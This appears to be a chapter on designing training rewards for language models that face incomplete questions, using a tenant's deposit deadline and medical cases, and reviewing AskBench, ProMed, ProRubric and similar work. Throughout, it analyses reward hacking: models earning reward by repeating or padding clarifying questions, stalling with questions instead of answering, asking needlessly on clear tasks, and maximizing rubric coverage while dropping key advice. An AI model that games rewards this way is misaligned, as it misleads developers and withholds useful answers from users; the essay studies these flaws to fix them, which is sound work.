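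The reward also shouldn't give separate points for stating an assumption, for the same reason that a rubric shouldn't give separate points for naming Texas. Ceron and colleagues use a language model to mark each response as US-biased or not. These marks are useful for comparing models, but they would be risky as a training reward if a single caveat could change them.

### Assumptions that contradict the user

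If a tenant mentions her flat in Austin and the response assumes California, comparing the assumed state with the stored one catches the mistake. But this check misses contradictions about other facts. Suppose she writes that she gave her landlord a letter with her new address, and the response assumes that he doesn't have it. The state is right, and the answer may be correct for a Texas tenant whose landlord is still waiting for an address, but it isn't correct for her.

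The developer can store a short list of the facts that each message establishes, and give 0 to any response whose assumptions conflict with one of them. A separate grader should check for conflicts by reading the message and the assumptions but not the answer, so that a correct number of days doesn't affect its verdict.

That grader needs testing too. Guo and Wolfe tested their rubrics by writing hypothetical responses for each prompt, having people label them compliant or not, and comparing the labels with the grader's verdicts. The same method works here if some responses contain planted contradictions and others have good reason to reject a user's claim. For example, a tenant who writes "my landlord in Texas has 14 days, right?" has the deadline wrong, and a response that corrects her isn't making a contradictory assumption.

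### Assumptions that remove the hard part

An assumption can be consistent with everything the user wrote and still skip the difficult part of the question. "Assuming you aren't pregnant and your kidneys are healthy, lisinopril is a reasonable first choice" may be correct for the patient it describes, but pregnancy and kidney health are the two facts that matter most, and the user may not know either.

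To check for this, the developer reverses the assumption and looks up the answer again. If the answer changes in a way that could cost the user money or harm her health, and nothing in the message makes the assumption likely, the response must say what to do if the assumption is false. For lisinopril, it could tell anyone who might be pregnant to take a test and speak to a doctor before starting the tablets, and mention that a blood test can check the kidneys.

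Some assumptions can go unstated. A response about the deposit on a flat can assume a residential lease without explaining Texas's 60-day rule for commercial leases, because few people asking about a flat have a commercial lease. Whoever writes the branch should list the facts that a response may not assume without saying so, because a grader left to decide this could end up rewarding long lists of exceptions.

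The wording of an assumption also matters. "Assuming your landlord has your forwarding address, 30 days" is correct in Texas, but a tenant who has never sent the address might overlook the assumption. "Your landlord doesn't have to return the deposit until you give him a forwarding address in writing" makes clear what she needs to do next.

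## Rewarding clarifying questions

The model can ask the tenant which state she rented in instead of assuming one. But "Which state was the flat in?" contains no deadline, so a grader that checks for a deadline gives it 0. To reward a clarifying question, the developer needs someone to answer it and a way to tell useful questions from useless ones.

### Turning complete questions into incomplete ones

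The usual method starts with a complete question and its reference answer. A language model removes some of the facts from the question and lists them in a checklist. Another language model, the user simulator, plays the user and reveals a removed fact only when the model being trained asks for it. The grader then compares the trained model's final answer with the reference answer, which is still correct because the removed facts haven't changed.

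For the deposit question, the developer might start with a tenant in Texas and a reference answer of 30 days, then delete "Texas". The checklist then has one item, the state. A question about the standard deduction could lose both the tax year and the filing status, so its checklist would have two items.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses this method to build the AskBench benchmark from existing test questions in maths, medicine, science and general reasoning. One half, AskMind, has 400 questions with missing facts. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain, and the question omits the details of his heart tracing. The other half, AskOverconfidence, has 400 questions that keep all the facts but add confident false claims, which the model must correct before answering.

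The simulator is a language model that plays the user. Its instructions include all the facts and direct it to answer only what the model has just asked, in its own words. It also decides whether each message from the model is a question or an answer, and grades the answers. A test conversation lasts at most three turns, and the model has to answer on the last one.

The checklist is the part most likely to go wrong. In a check of 50 AskMind questions, 45 had complete checklists and 44 had objective ones. Some of the weaker lists included details that didn't really decide the answer, and a reward based on them teaches the model to ask needless questions. The developer can catch these details with the substitution test, which keeps a fact on the checklist only if changing it changes the answer. For the deposit question, the developer would keep the state and remove the size of the deposit.

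### How AskBench scores each turn

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks, but for nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks for some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks for the whole checklist | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

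Zhao and colleagues used these rewards with GRPO to train a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, on maths and medical questions. They made one version with questions that lacked facts and another with questions that contained false claims.

The next table shows how both did on AskMind. Coverage is the share of answered conversations in which the model obtained every fact on the checklist before answering. The needless-question column shows the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one more question after it had every fact. The last column shows how often the model did a clear task without asking anything on IN3, a separate set of clear and vague tasks for AI agents.

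| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Needless questions | Clear tasks answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before training | 0.332 | 0.214 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
| Trained on missing facts | 0.615 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 0.625 |
| Trained on false claims | 0.617 | 0.807 | 0.141 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.567 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The rise in coverage is good evidence that the reward taught the model to ask. The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model also got much better at complete questions. Its score on the medical test MedQA rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, and the second version reached 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Learning to ask questions shouldn't give a small model that much medical knowledge, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the gain. Gemini also answered 57% of AskMind correctly, though it collected the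 full checklist only 12% of the time, so many of the missing facts can't have been essential.

Imitation worked less well than reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same model to copy good conversations, its coverage rose to 0.579, but its score on a sample of HealthBench fell from 0.526 to 0.247. The version trained with rewards based on missing facts scored 0.606.

The trained models also asked needless questions. The drop from 1.000 to 0.625 on clear tasks probably means the model asked on three of only eight tasks, since every figure in that column is a multiple of one eighth. The results on AskOverconfidence are stronger evidence. The version trained on false claims asked at least one needless question in 46.3% of conversations, and in 68.8% of those on medical questions. The other version did so in 51.1% of the medical conversations.

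### Asking twice

Some of this may come from the reward itself. The formula counts the checklist items that the model asks about in its latest message, even if it has asked about them before. It also gives −2.0 to any answer before the last turn, and the appendices contain no exception for a model that already has all the facts. (If the "last turn" meant the turn with the answer, no answer could be early and the −2.0 would never apply.)

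Suppose a Texan asks the deposit question without naming the state, the conversation can have up to three turns, and it ends when the model answers. Zhao and colleagues don't say how they combine the rewards from different turns, so assume training adds them up. The right-hand column shows a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct answer on any turn and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 (an invented penalty) for each fact the model requests.

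| What the model does | AskBench formula | Correct answer minus charges |
|---|---|---|
| Says "21 days" at once | −2.0 | 0 |
| Asks for the state, says "30 days" | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Asks for the state twice, says "30 days" | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Asks for the state, then the rent, says "30 days" | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Asks for the state twice, says "21 days" | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Asks for the state three times, never answers | 0 | −0.3 |

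Under the printed formula, the best conversation for the user (the second row) scores lower than one in which the model asks three times and never answers. The same problem appears within a single turn. Once the tenant has said "Texas", asking her again earns 1.0, while telling her the deadline earns −2.0.

A model that fully exploited this flaw in the formula would ask a needless question almost every time it had a spare turn. On AskMind, the version trained on missing facts asked one in only 3.0% of conversations, so the code may differ from the formula, or the judge may not give credit for repeated questions. The model may also have had few spare turns, since the AskMind checklists that Zhao and colleagues checked averaged 3.7 items. The same version's rate was 9.7% on maths problems that each lacked one fact, and 21.0% on AskOverconfidence, where checklists averaged 2.3 items. A higher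 rate when fewer items are missing is consistent with the flaw, but those tests also differ from AskMind in other ways.

### Charging for questions

With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the deposit question, asking raises the chance from 50%, the best the model can do by guessing California, to 100%. *Ask or Answer*, which deals with health misinformation, describes a reward based on the same principle. On each turn the model either asks another question or gives its correction, and the reward weighs the expected gain from asking against the penalty.

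A penalty for asking questions can fail under GRPO. All the conversations in a group normally have the same simulated user. Suppose she is in California, and the model guesses 21 days, which is correct there, in four of eight conversations and asks first in the other four. Guessing earns 1 and asking earns 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.05, so asking gets an advantage of −1 and guessing gets +1. If she is in Texas or New York, guessing earns 0 and asking earns 0.9, so asking gets +1 and guessing gets −1. Half of the users are Californians, so these advantages cancel out and the model doesn't learn to ask. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because GRPO scales up whatever difference is left.

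One solution is to leave out the division. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a medical model from China, did this to keep differences in difficulty between tasks from distorting training. In the example, asking then gets −0.05 with Californians and +0.45 with everyone else, for an average of +0.2. Another solution is to give the simulated tenant a different state in each of the eight conversations, so that the model's lucky and unlucky guesses end up in the same group.

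It may also help to wait until later in training to penalize questions. A model that hasn't yet learned the Texas deadline can't answer any better after the user says "Texas", so an early penalty would teach it to stop asking. *Baichuan-M2* similarly gives a bonus for brevity only once a group's scores are high enough, and never to the weakest responses in the group.

### Asking again for facts the user has given

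A model that asks "Which state?" after a tenant has written "my flat in Austin" wastes her time, but AskBench's measure of needless questions would often miss this. It counts questions as needless only once the model has all the information on the checklist. If the model still lacks the user's filing status, it can ask for the tax year three times without affecting the measure.

The best counter-measure is to reward only new facts. In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) split each medical case into short facts. After every reply from the simulated patient, the model writes a summary of what it understands about the case, and another language model checks which of the facts appear there. A question earns points for each fact newly added to the summary, so a repeated question earns nothing. If a fact drops out of the summary, the model loses the points for it, so it can't gain by forgetting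 and relearning.

In their experiments, which also used GRPO, this method beat the best earlier methods by 6.29% on average and beat answering without asking by 54.45%. Ding and colleagues also point out that long questions can be rewarded too much. If training spreads the reward evenly over every word the model writes, a long question gets more of it than a short one, so they give each question its own reward instead.

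The developer also has to decide what counts as a repeated question. In *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (2025), simulated clients sometimes leave out details or reply vaguely, and the lawyer model has to ask again. A flat penalty for repeats would discourage these necessary follow-ups. Rewarding new facts works for both necessary and needless repeats, because a second question earns a reward only if the client's reply adds a new fact.

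### Asking for everything

AskBench's formula gives 1.0 to any message that covers the whole checklist, with no penalty for questions that aren't on it. A model could therefore learn to send everyone with a housing problem the same long list of questions about their state, move-out date, rent, type of lease, age and so on.

ProMed's reward has a related weakness. Ding and colleagues weight each fact by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer when the model learns the fact, taken over every order in which it could learn the facts. This suits facts that matter only in combination. In the deposit question, whether the tenant has sent her forwarding address in writing matters if she rented in Texas, and a method that scored each fact separately might miss that.

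The trouble comes in the next step, where a formula turns the values into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of a fact = exp(its value) / sum of exp(value) over all facts

Suppose the tenant is in Texas and the model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.3 before it knows the state and 1 afterwards. The state's value is then ln(1/0.3) = 1.20. If the case also lists her age, her rent and the floor she lived on, which don't affect the deadline, each of those has a value of 0. The state gets a weight of 3.33/6.33 = 0.53 and the others get 0.16 each. Asking the three irrelevant questions therefore adds 0.47 to the reward, nearly as much as asking about the state, and the formula subtracts nothing for asking them. Using the values directly, instead of converting them to weights, would give the three questions nothing.

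*HiL Bench*, which tests coding agents on tasks with missing information, uses a reward called Ask-F1. Like the citation F1 described earlier, it combines two shares: the share of the model's questions that target something missing and the share of the missing information that the model asks about. On the deposit question, where only the state is missing, asking for just the state scores 1. Asking for the state and four irrelevant facts gives shares of 0.2 and 1, for an F1 of 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33. The paper reports that training on this reward improved both shares and the number of tasks completed. If nothing is missing, the second share is 0/0, so user questions that already include all the necessary facts need a separate rule.

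Limits on questions are cruder but easier to check. The instructions for the doctor model in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) cap the number of questions and allow two to four closely related items in each. Any penalty for asking should apply to each item rather than each message, or the model will put all its items into one message.

Rewarding clarifying questions only works if the model can tell which fact matters. *QuestBench* (2025) tests this skill with problems that each lack exactly one piece of information, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview picked correctly in 91% of one set of maths word problems, but in only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems. That model is now two years old, and newer ones may do much better. Even so, a model that can solve a complete problem may not be able to find what's missing from an incomplete one. Legal questions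 often resemble the logic puzzles, because the model has to work out which rules might apply before it can see which fact it needs.

### Asking to avoid answering

A model can also use questions to delay answering. If it can't give the correct Texas deadline, it earns nothing by answering, but it can still earn points if each question is rewarded. Under AskBench's formula, a model that asks for the state twice and then gives the wrong deadline still earns a total of 1.0.

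*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a medical model by scoring every turn. A judge rates each message on eight scales, including safety, empathy and how well the model gathers information. An unsafe message scores −1.0 whatever its other merits, and one with bad reasoning or wrong facts scores −0.75. At the end, the diagnosis scores 1.0 if right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong. If these rewards are simply added up and a polite question typically scores 0.5 (an invented figure), two extra questions add as much reward as the correct diagnosis. Averaging the turn scores instead of adding them would remove this incentive to ask extra questions.

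In a quarter of the training conversations for *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the successor to *Baichuan-M2*, the model joins midway through a consultation, just after the patient has asked a question, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is or how to treat it. The model must respond to the patient before continuing with its own questions. A developer could do the same for law by having the simulated tenant ask, "But can he keep my money?" and checking that the model's next message addresses the question.

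The most direct way to discourage needless clarifying questions is to include complete questions in training. Zhao and colleagues describe their training batches as samples of incomplete questions, so asking first was always right, and a model that always asked would have done as well as one that asked only when necessary. Under their formula, adding complete questions alone wouldn't have fixed this. A complete question has an empty checklist, so any clarifying question on the first turn earns −0.8, while a correct answer still earns −2.0.

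The reward with charges handles both kinds of question. Suppose again that 40% of users don't name their state and that the model knows all three deadlines.

| What the model does | Average reward, all questions incomplete | Average reward, 60% complete |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks, assumes California if it has to | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always asks for the state | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Asks only if the state is missing | 0.90 | 0.96 |

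Only a mixture of complete and incomplete questions favours a model that reads the message before asking for more information. The complete questions should resemble the incomplete ones in length and style, or the model may learn to tell them apart by appearance. Some complete questions should only hint at the user's state, for example by naming a city.

### Simulators that always reply

Simulated users are more patient and better informed than real ones, and a model can learn to rely on that. Part of the reward in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is +1 for each turn when the simulated patient answers normally and −2 for each turn when it refuses. If the patient never refuses, the model earns a point for every question, whether or not the reply is useful.

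A simulator can also reveal too much. The *Baichuan-M2* team wanted a small simulator to save compute, but small models volunteered facts that nobody had asked for, contradicted the patient's record, and ended conversations too early or not at all. If a simulated tenant mentions Texas in reply to "Tell me more", the model never has to work out that the state matters. The team divided the simulator into three parts, which decide when the conversation is over, give the patient a personality, and check each reply against the record. Giving a personality to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, made it reveal more private details and stick less closely to the record. *Baichuan-M3* dropped talkative patients altogether because they made conversations hard to reproduce.

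AskBench's simulated user can supply every fact on the checklist, but many real patients can't report their kidney function because they have never had it tested. A model trained only with well-informed users learns to expect that every question will get the answer it needs. *TrustMed-RL* instructs its doctor model to treat "I don't know" as unknown, not as "no", and not to return to that topic. The developer can withhold some facts from the simulated patient and write a reference answer for that case. For lisinopril, the answer would list the tests to have before starting the tablets.

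Users can also be wrong. The simulated clients in *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, say what they believe, but the grading follows the court record. In one failure, a client thinks an agreement is invalid, and the model asks questions that confirm this theory, then repeats it in its legal memo. Similarly, a Texas tenant who told her landlord her new address by phone might say only that he has it. The law requires it in writing, so a good model asks how she gave it to him. A model can't learn to ask this from a simulator that just reads "forwarding address: yes" from a list.

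Real users also lose patience. If one in ten gives up each time the model asks a question (an invented figure), 90% of users get an answer after one question and 81% after two. A developer with records of real conversations could measure this rate and have simulated users quit at the same rate. The penalty for asking a question would then be based on data instead of a guess, although it would not account for the annoyance of users who stay.

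Rewarding the information the model gets from the simulated user is also safer than rewarding how good its questions look. *RPS* (2026), which studies how to draw facts out of people in simulated interviews between lawyers and clients, includes a prompt for a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how effective a questioning strategy will be on the next turn. Because this rating is made before the client replies, using it as a reward would favour questions that sound searching, whether or not the reply contained anything new.

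### Asking for the place with a menu

The most important fact missing from a legal question is often the jurisdiction, and software can collect that without any training. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that has every user select a location when they ask a question. A model then checks whether other facts are missing, and if so the system shows the user multiple-choice questions about them.

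Yao and colleagues trained a network to identify which facts to ask for. They took complete legal cases, hid some of the key facts at random and used reinforcement learning to teach the network to predict the hidden ones. This is close to AskBench's method, but the network chooses from facts that mattered in earlier cases instead of writing its own questions. *MAP-Law* (2026) adds a way to decide when to stop gathering information. It tracks the elements the law requires for a claim, which of them the facts and sources collected so far have settled, and whether another search is likely to help.

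A hundred users compared Yao and colleagues' system with GPT-4o and two commercial legal assistants. They rated its accuracy 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for GPT-4o, and 90% preferred it. Users can judge whether a system is pleasant to use, but they often can't tell whether its legal advice is correct, so their rating is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

A menu leaves the model with fewer questions to learn to ask, but its wording matters. A tenant who has just left a flat in Houston may already be living in Los Angeles. If the menu is for her current location, she will choose California and get the wrong deadline, so it should be for the flat's location instead.

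## Rewarding several conditional answers

A model that doesn't know the tenant's state can also tell her that the deadline is 21 days in California, 30 in Texas and 14 in New York, and let her pick hers. This is a conditional answer with three branches. If the reference has the same three branches, a grader can check each one. The developer still has to combine those checks into a single reward and decide how to score a response that leaves out a branch, gets one wrong or adds branches for the other 47 states.

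### Precision, recall and F1

Two measures do most of the work. Precision is the share of the response's branches that are right. Recall is the share of the needed branches that the response gives correctly. F1 combines them, as it did earlier for citations and clarifying questions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals 2 × correct branches / (branches given + branches needed), which is easier to calculate by hand and gives 0 when nothing is correct. The table compares a grader that looks only for the numbers with one that also checks whether each number is paired with the right state.

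| Response | F1, numbers only | Precision, with binding | Recall, with binding | F1, with binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 21 or 30 days, depending on the state | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California 21, Texas 30, New York 14 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| California 21, Texas 14, New York 30 | 1.0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| California 21, Texas 30 | 0.8 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| California 21 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |

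The first response sounds well informed but leaves the tenant to guess which of three deadlines is hers. The third would lead a New York landlord to return the deposit 16 days late and lose any right to keep part of it. A grader that ignores binding gives both full marks. The third response's swap is a realistic mistake, because CrossLex found that models can choose the right set of conclusions and still attach them to the wrong jurisdictions.

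Plain recall weights every state equally, so "New York 14" alone scores the same 0.5 as "California 21", although California has more than twice as many users in the example. The developer can instead define recall as the share of users whose own state's deadline appears correctly in the response. California alone then has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while New York alone has 0.2 and 0.33. Weighting by users gives the model little reason to learn the law of a small state, so a developer who cares about small states should set a minimum weight for each branch.

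Precision should keep counting every branch equally. If it used the same weights, mistakes about states with few users would barely lower the score, and the model could include many of them in its answer with little penalty.

### A list of all fifty states

Suppose the model gives an answer for every state and gets 40 right and ten wrong, including Texas. Its F1 score depends heavily on which branches the developer has written and how each one counts toward the score.

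| Response | Reference has 3 branches | Reference has 50, counted equally | Reference has 50, recall weighted by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three correct branches | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Fifty branches, ten wrong, including Texas | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Fifty branches, all right | 0.11 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first column, the grader has nothing to compare the other 47 lines with, so it counts them as wrong even when they are right. Leaving them out of the calculation would raise the faulty list's score to 0.67, but the model could then add any number of unchecked lines without lowering its score.

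The second column is worse for users, because the short answer gives every tenant in the example her deadline but scores 0.11, while the long list gives Texans the wrong deadline and scores 0.80. A developer who completes the reference for all fifty states and then scores with plain F1 trains the model to recite the whole list.

Weighting recall by users ranks the two correctly. But a fully correct list of fifty states still ties with the three-line answer, because F1 doesn't account for the effort of reading a longer answer. The developer can account for it by subtracting a penalty for each branch, for example 0.05, from the share of users who get their own deadline. An answer that covers only California then scores 0.45, one that covers California and Texas scores 0.70, one that covers all three states scores 0.85, and the fully correct fifty-state list scores −1.5.

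A correct branch is then worth adding only if more than 5% of users need it. Real tenants live in all fifty states, and most states would have less than 5% of them. So a short list must be labeled with the states it covers, or a tenant in Ohio may think one of the three deadlines applies to her.

### Training on sets of answers

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) is a set of questions about long documents in which some answers apply only under certain conditions. Models did especially poorly at selecting the right conditions. *KGCaRe* (2026) explains that the question often leaves these conditions out, and a model has to gather them from several sections of the document. The same is true of the deposit question, where the Texas rule about a written forwarding address matters whether or not the tenant mentions it.

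AmbigQA (2020) handled ambiguous questions by having people re-annotate them. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this takes too much work to scale up, and automates it. Five language models with a search tool answered 49,938 factual questions 16 times each. After answers that matched the reference were discarded, four other models voted on whether the search evidence supported each remaining answer, and those that won the vote were kept. This found additional valid answers for 19.0% of the questions. The figure was 27.6% in MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts.

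They then trained models with GRPO on a reward built from F1:

reward = 1 − α × (1 − F1)

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much reward an incomplete answer loses. A well-formed response with no correct answer gets 0.1, and a badly formed one gets 0. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 48.4% on four benchmarks of multi-step questions, against 46.2% for an earlier 32-billion-parameter model trained on single answers.

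This is good evidence that models can learn from a reward for sets of answers. But the stored answers have no contexts attached, so the same reward would give "14, 21, 30" full marks on the deposit question. A developer could store "Texas: 30 days" as one answer, but the grader would then need to recognize the pair in other wordings, and Zhang and colleagues count only exact matches during training.

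The method also has a filter that discards all 16 of a model's answers to a question if none matches the reference, on the grounds that the model probably can't solve the question. With a reference of 21 days, a model that answered "30 days" every time would lose all its answers, and Texas would never enter the set. The method is more useful for finding questions that may depend on context, so that a lawyer can add the contexts.

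### Stating probabilities

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) fix the number of answers in advance. The model gives, say, three different answers in one response, and its reward is the number of them that appear in the reference set. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and its reward is reduced by the average squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

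On the deposit question, suppose the grader is given each user's state and accepts only that state's deadline. A model that lists all three deadlines always includes the right one, so it earns 1 minus the penalty. If it gives 21 days a probability of 0.5, 30 days 0.3 and 14 days 0.2, matching the invented user shares, it earns 0.79 on average. Giving each deadline a probability of one third earns 0.78, and giving 21 days a probability of 1 earns 0.67. Honest probabilities therefore earn the most, though only slightly more than equal ones.

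Honest probabilities are of little use to this tenant, however. They show what share of the people who ask this question live in each state, but she already knows which state she lives in. She needs to know which state each answer applies to. Probabilities suit questions where the user can't supply the missing fact, such as which of several diseases is causing a fever.

Puri and colleagues tested both kinds of gap with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. In the first test, the model had to give three possible diagnoses from a short description of a patient. In the second, it had to answer factual questions after the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Each question still had one right answer, but the model could no longer determine it with certainty. The table shows the versions without stated confidence. The model trained on single answers had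 three separate tries at each question.

| Test | Training | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Single answers | 0.62 | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Sets of answers | 0.79 | 42% |
| Missing paragraphs | Single answers | 0.17 | 19% |
| Missing paragraphs | Sets of answers | 0.27 | 19% |

(For the models trained on single answers, the last column gives the accuracy of one of the three tries, picked at random.)

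Training on sets of answers produced more correct answers in both tests, but on diagnosis the first answer was right less often, which is worse for anyone who reads only that one. The training may not have caused this drop, because when the model trained on single answers was asked for three diagnoses at once, its first answer was also right 42% of the time.

The fixed number of answers causes a separate problem. If a tenant asks specifically about Texas, a model that must give three different deadlines has to make up two of them, and this reward doesn't penalize wrong answers.

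### Wrong branches and missing ones

F1 penalizes wrong branches only lightly. Suppose the model is sure of its answers for California and Texas but unsure of its answer for New York. Leaving New York out gives an F1 of 0.8. Adding a guess gives 1.0 if it is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 40%. The reward therefore encourages some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

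Grading a criterion only as met or not met is worse still, because it treats a wrong statement the same as a missing one. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that labels each criterion correct, missing or wrong, scores these as +1, 0 and −1, and averages the scores. The grader marks a criterion wrong only for a factual error, an invented claim, a contradiction or something similar, not for imprecision alone.

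With these scores, a guess about New York raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. The developer can raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for errors. If a wrong branch loses 4 points and a correct one gains 1, including a branch raises the expected score only if the model is right more than 80% of the time.

The average can still give the same score to two responses that differ in an important way. A response that gets California and Texas right but New York wrong scores (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, the same as one that gets California right and leaves out the other two states. Weighting each state by its share of users gives the first response 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second 0.5, but whether the first is better depends on how much harm the wrong deadline does in New York.

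Zhu and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring on a small model, Qwen3-4B, using the same medical rubrics. The model averaged 49.26 across six medical benchmarks with met-or-not-met scoring and 51.51 with the three labels. Late in training, its responses averaged 5,223 tokens (word fragments) with met-or-not-met scoring and 4,738 with the three labels, which fits the idea that penalizing errors discourages padding. They trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the gap. Both versions also got worse at following simple instructions, with scores on a separate test falling from 87% to about 45%. A further change, which compared responses directly when their rewards were tied, brought that score back up to 75%.

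One of their examples shows that even with three labels, a grader can miss a binding error. A question asked for a radiation dose rate, and the rubric required 2.14 millirem per hour. One response calculated 2.136, attached the wrong unit, "per second", and converted this to 7,690 millirem per hour. The grader still marked all seven criteria correct. It may have found the expected number without checking the unit. A careless grader would make the same mistake with "30 days" in an answer about New York if it didn't check what the number was attached to.

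### When paying for coverage makes advice worse

A rubric with a criterion for each branch pays for coverage, and the clearest evidence of what that can do comes from medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested additive scoring, in which the grader checks each criterion separately and adds up the points:

additive reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all positive criteria

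(Criteria for bad behaviour have negative weights, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1.)

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. They then scored its responses to HealthBench conversations for coverage and appropriateness, each with a maximum of 100. Coverage was the score on the rubric written for each conversation. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

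Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who tracked only coverage would have thought training was going well. Responses became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion required it to ask for the missing details that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give conditional guidance for the likely scenarios. The length of a response is therefore not evidence that it contains useful branches.

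The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests, and pays for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria:

group result = 1 if every criterion in the group is met, otherwise 0

grouped reward = total weight of the groups with result 1 / total weight of all groups

A group's weight is the sum of the absolute values of its criteria's weights. A criterion that describes bad behaviour counts as met if the response avoids that behaviour. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the whole group.

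| Training of the 4-billion-weight model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive scoring | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive scoring, shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Original criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that additive scoring had lost. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points, so most of the gain came from grouping. Halving the maximum length made responses 42% shorter but hardly helped, so long answers weren't the main cause of the loss. The all-or-nothing rule isn't essential, since a version with partial credit for each group worked about as well as ProRubric. So did having the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. None of the better methods scores each criterion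 alone and adds up the results.

With every reward in the table, the model's responses were still less appropriate after training than before. Group scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by satisfying the others. The paper describes a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car crash, whose rubric is split into four groups weighted 59, 118, 36 and 20. A response that fails the emergency group can still earn the other 174 of the 233 points, or 75% of the reward.

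The same model scored higher on appropriateness when trained to copy good responses from a public collection than when trained with ProRubric. It reached 66.3, with about the same coverage. But its score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell by 5.7 points, while the ProRubric version's score stayed level.

Language models produced all of these grades, and the size of the fall depends on which model did the grading. The main grader agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). With a grader from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric also rated the untrained model's medical answers better, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference. The decline therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

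### Editing answers before training

The researchers could see part of the problem before training the model. They edited its answers to 300 medical questions, one kind of edit at a time, and measured how much each kind changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Additive scoring | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
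| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a risky, unnecessary test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row shows how much the reward moves when nothing important changes, so differences of about a point mean little. Under additive scoring, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by less than that, while mentioning one more item raised it by 7.3 points. A model can therefore increase its reward by dropping that advice and mentioning another item.

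Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric's failure clauses heavily penalized the unnecessary test. But deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric, which is surprisingly little for a method meant to stop a model from making up for that omission. One possible reason is that the untrained answers often failed the relevant group already, so the deletion could not lower their score for it.

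### From medical rubrics to lists of states

This study concerned medical rubrics in general. None of its experiments tested lists of jurisdictions, so applying the results to them is an inference.

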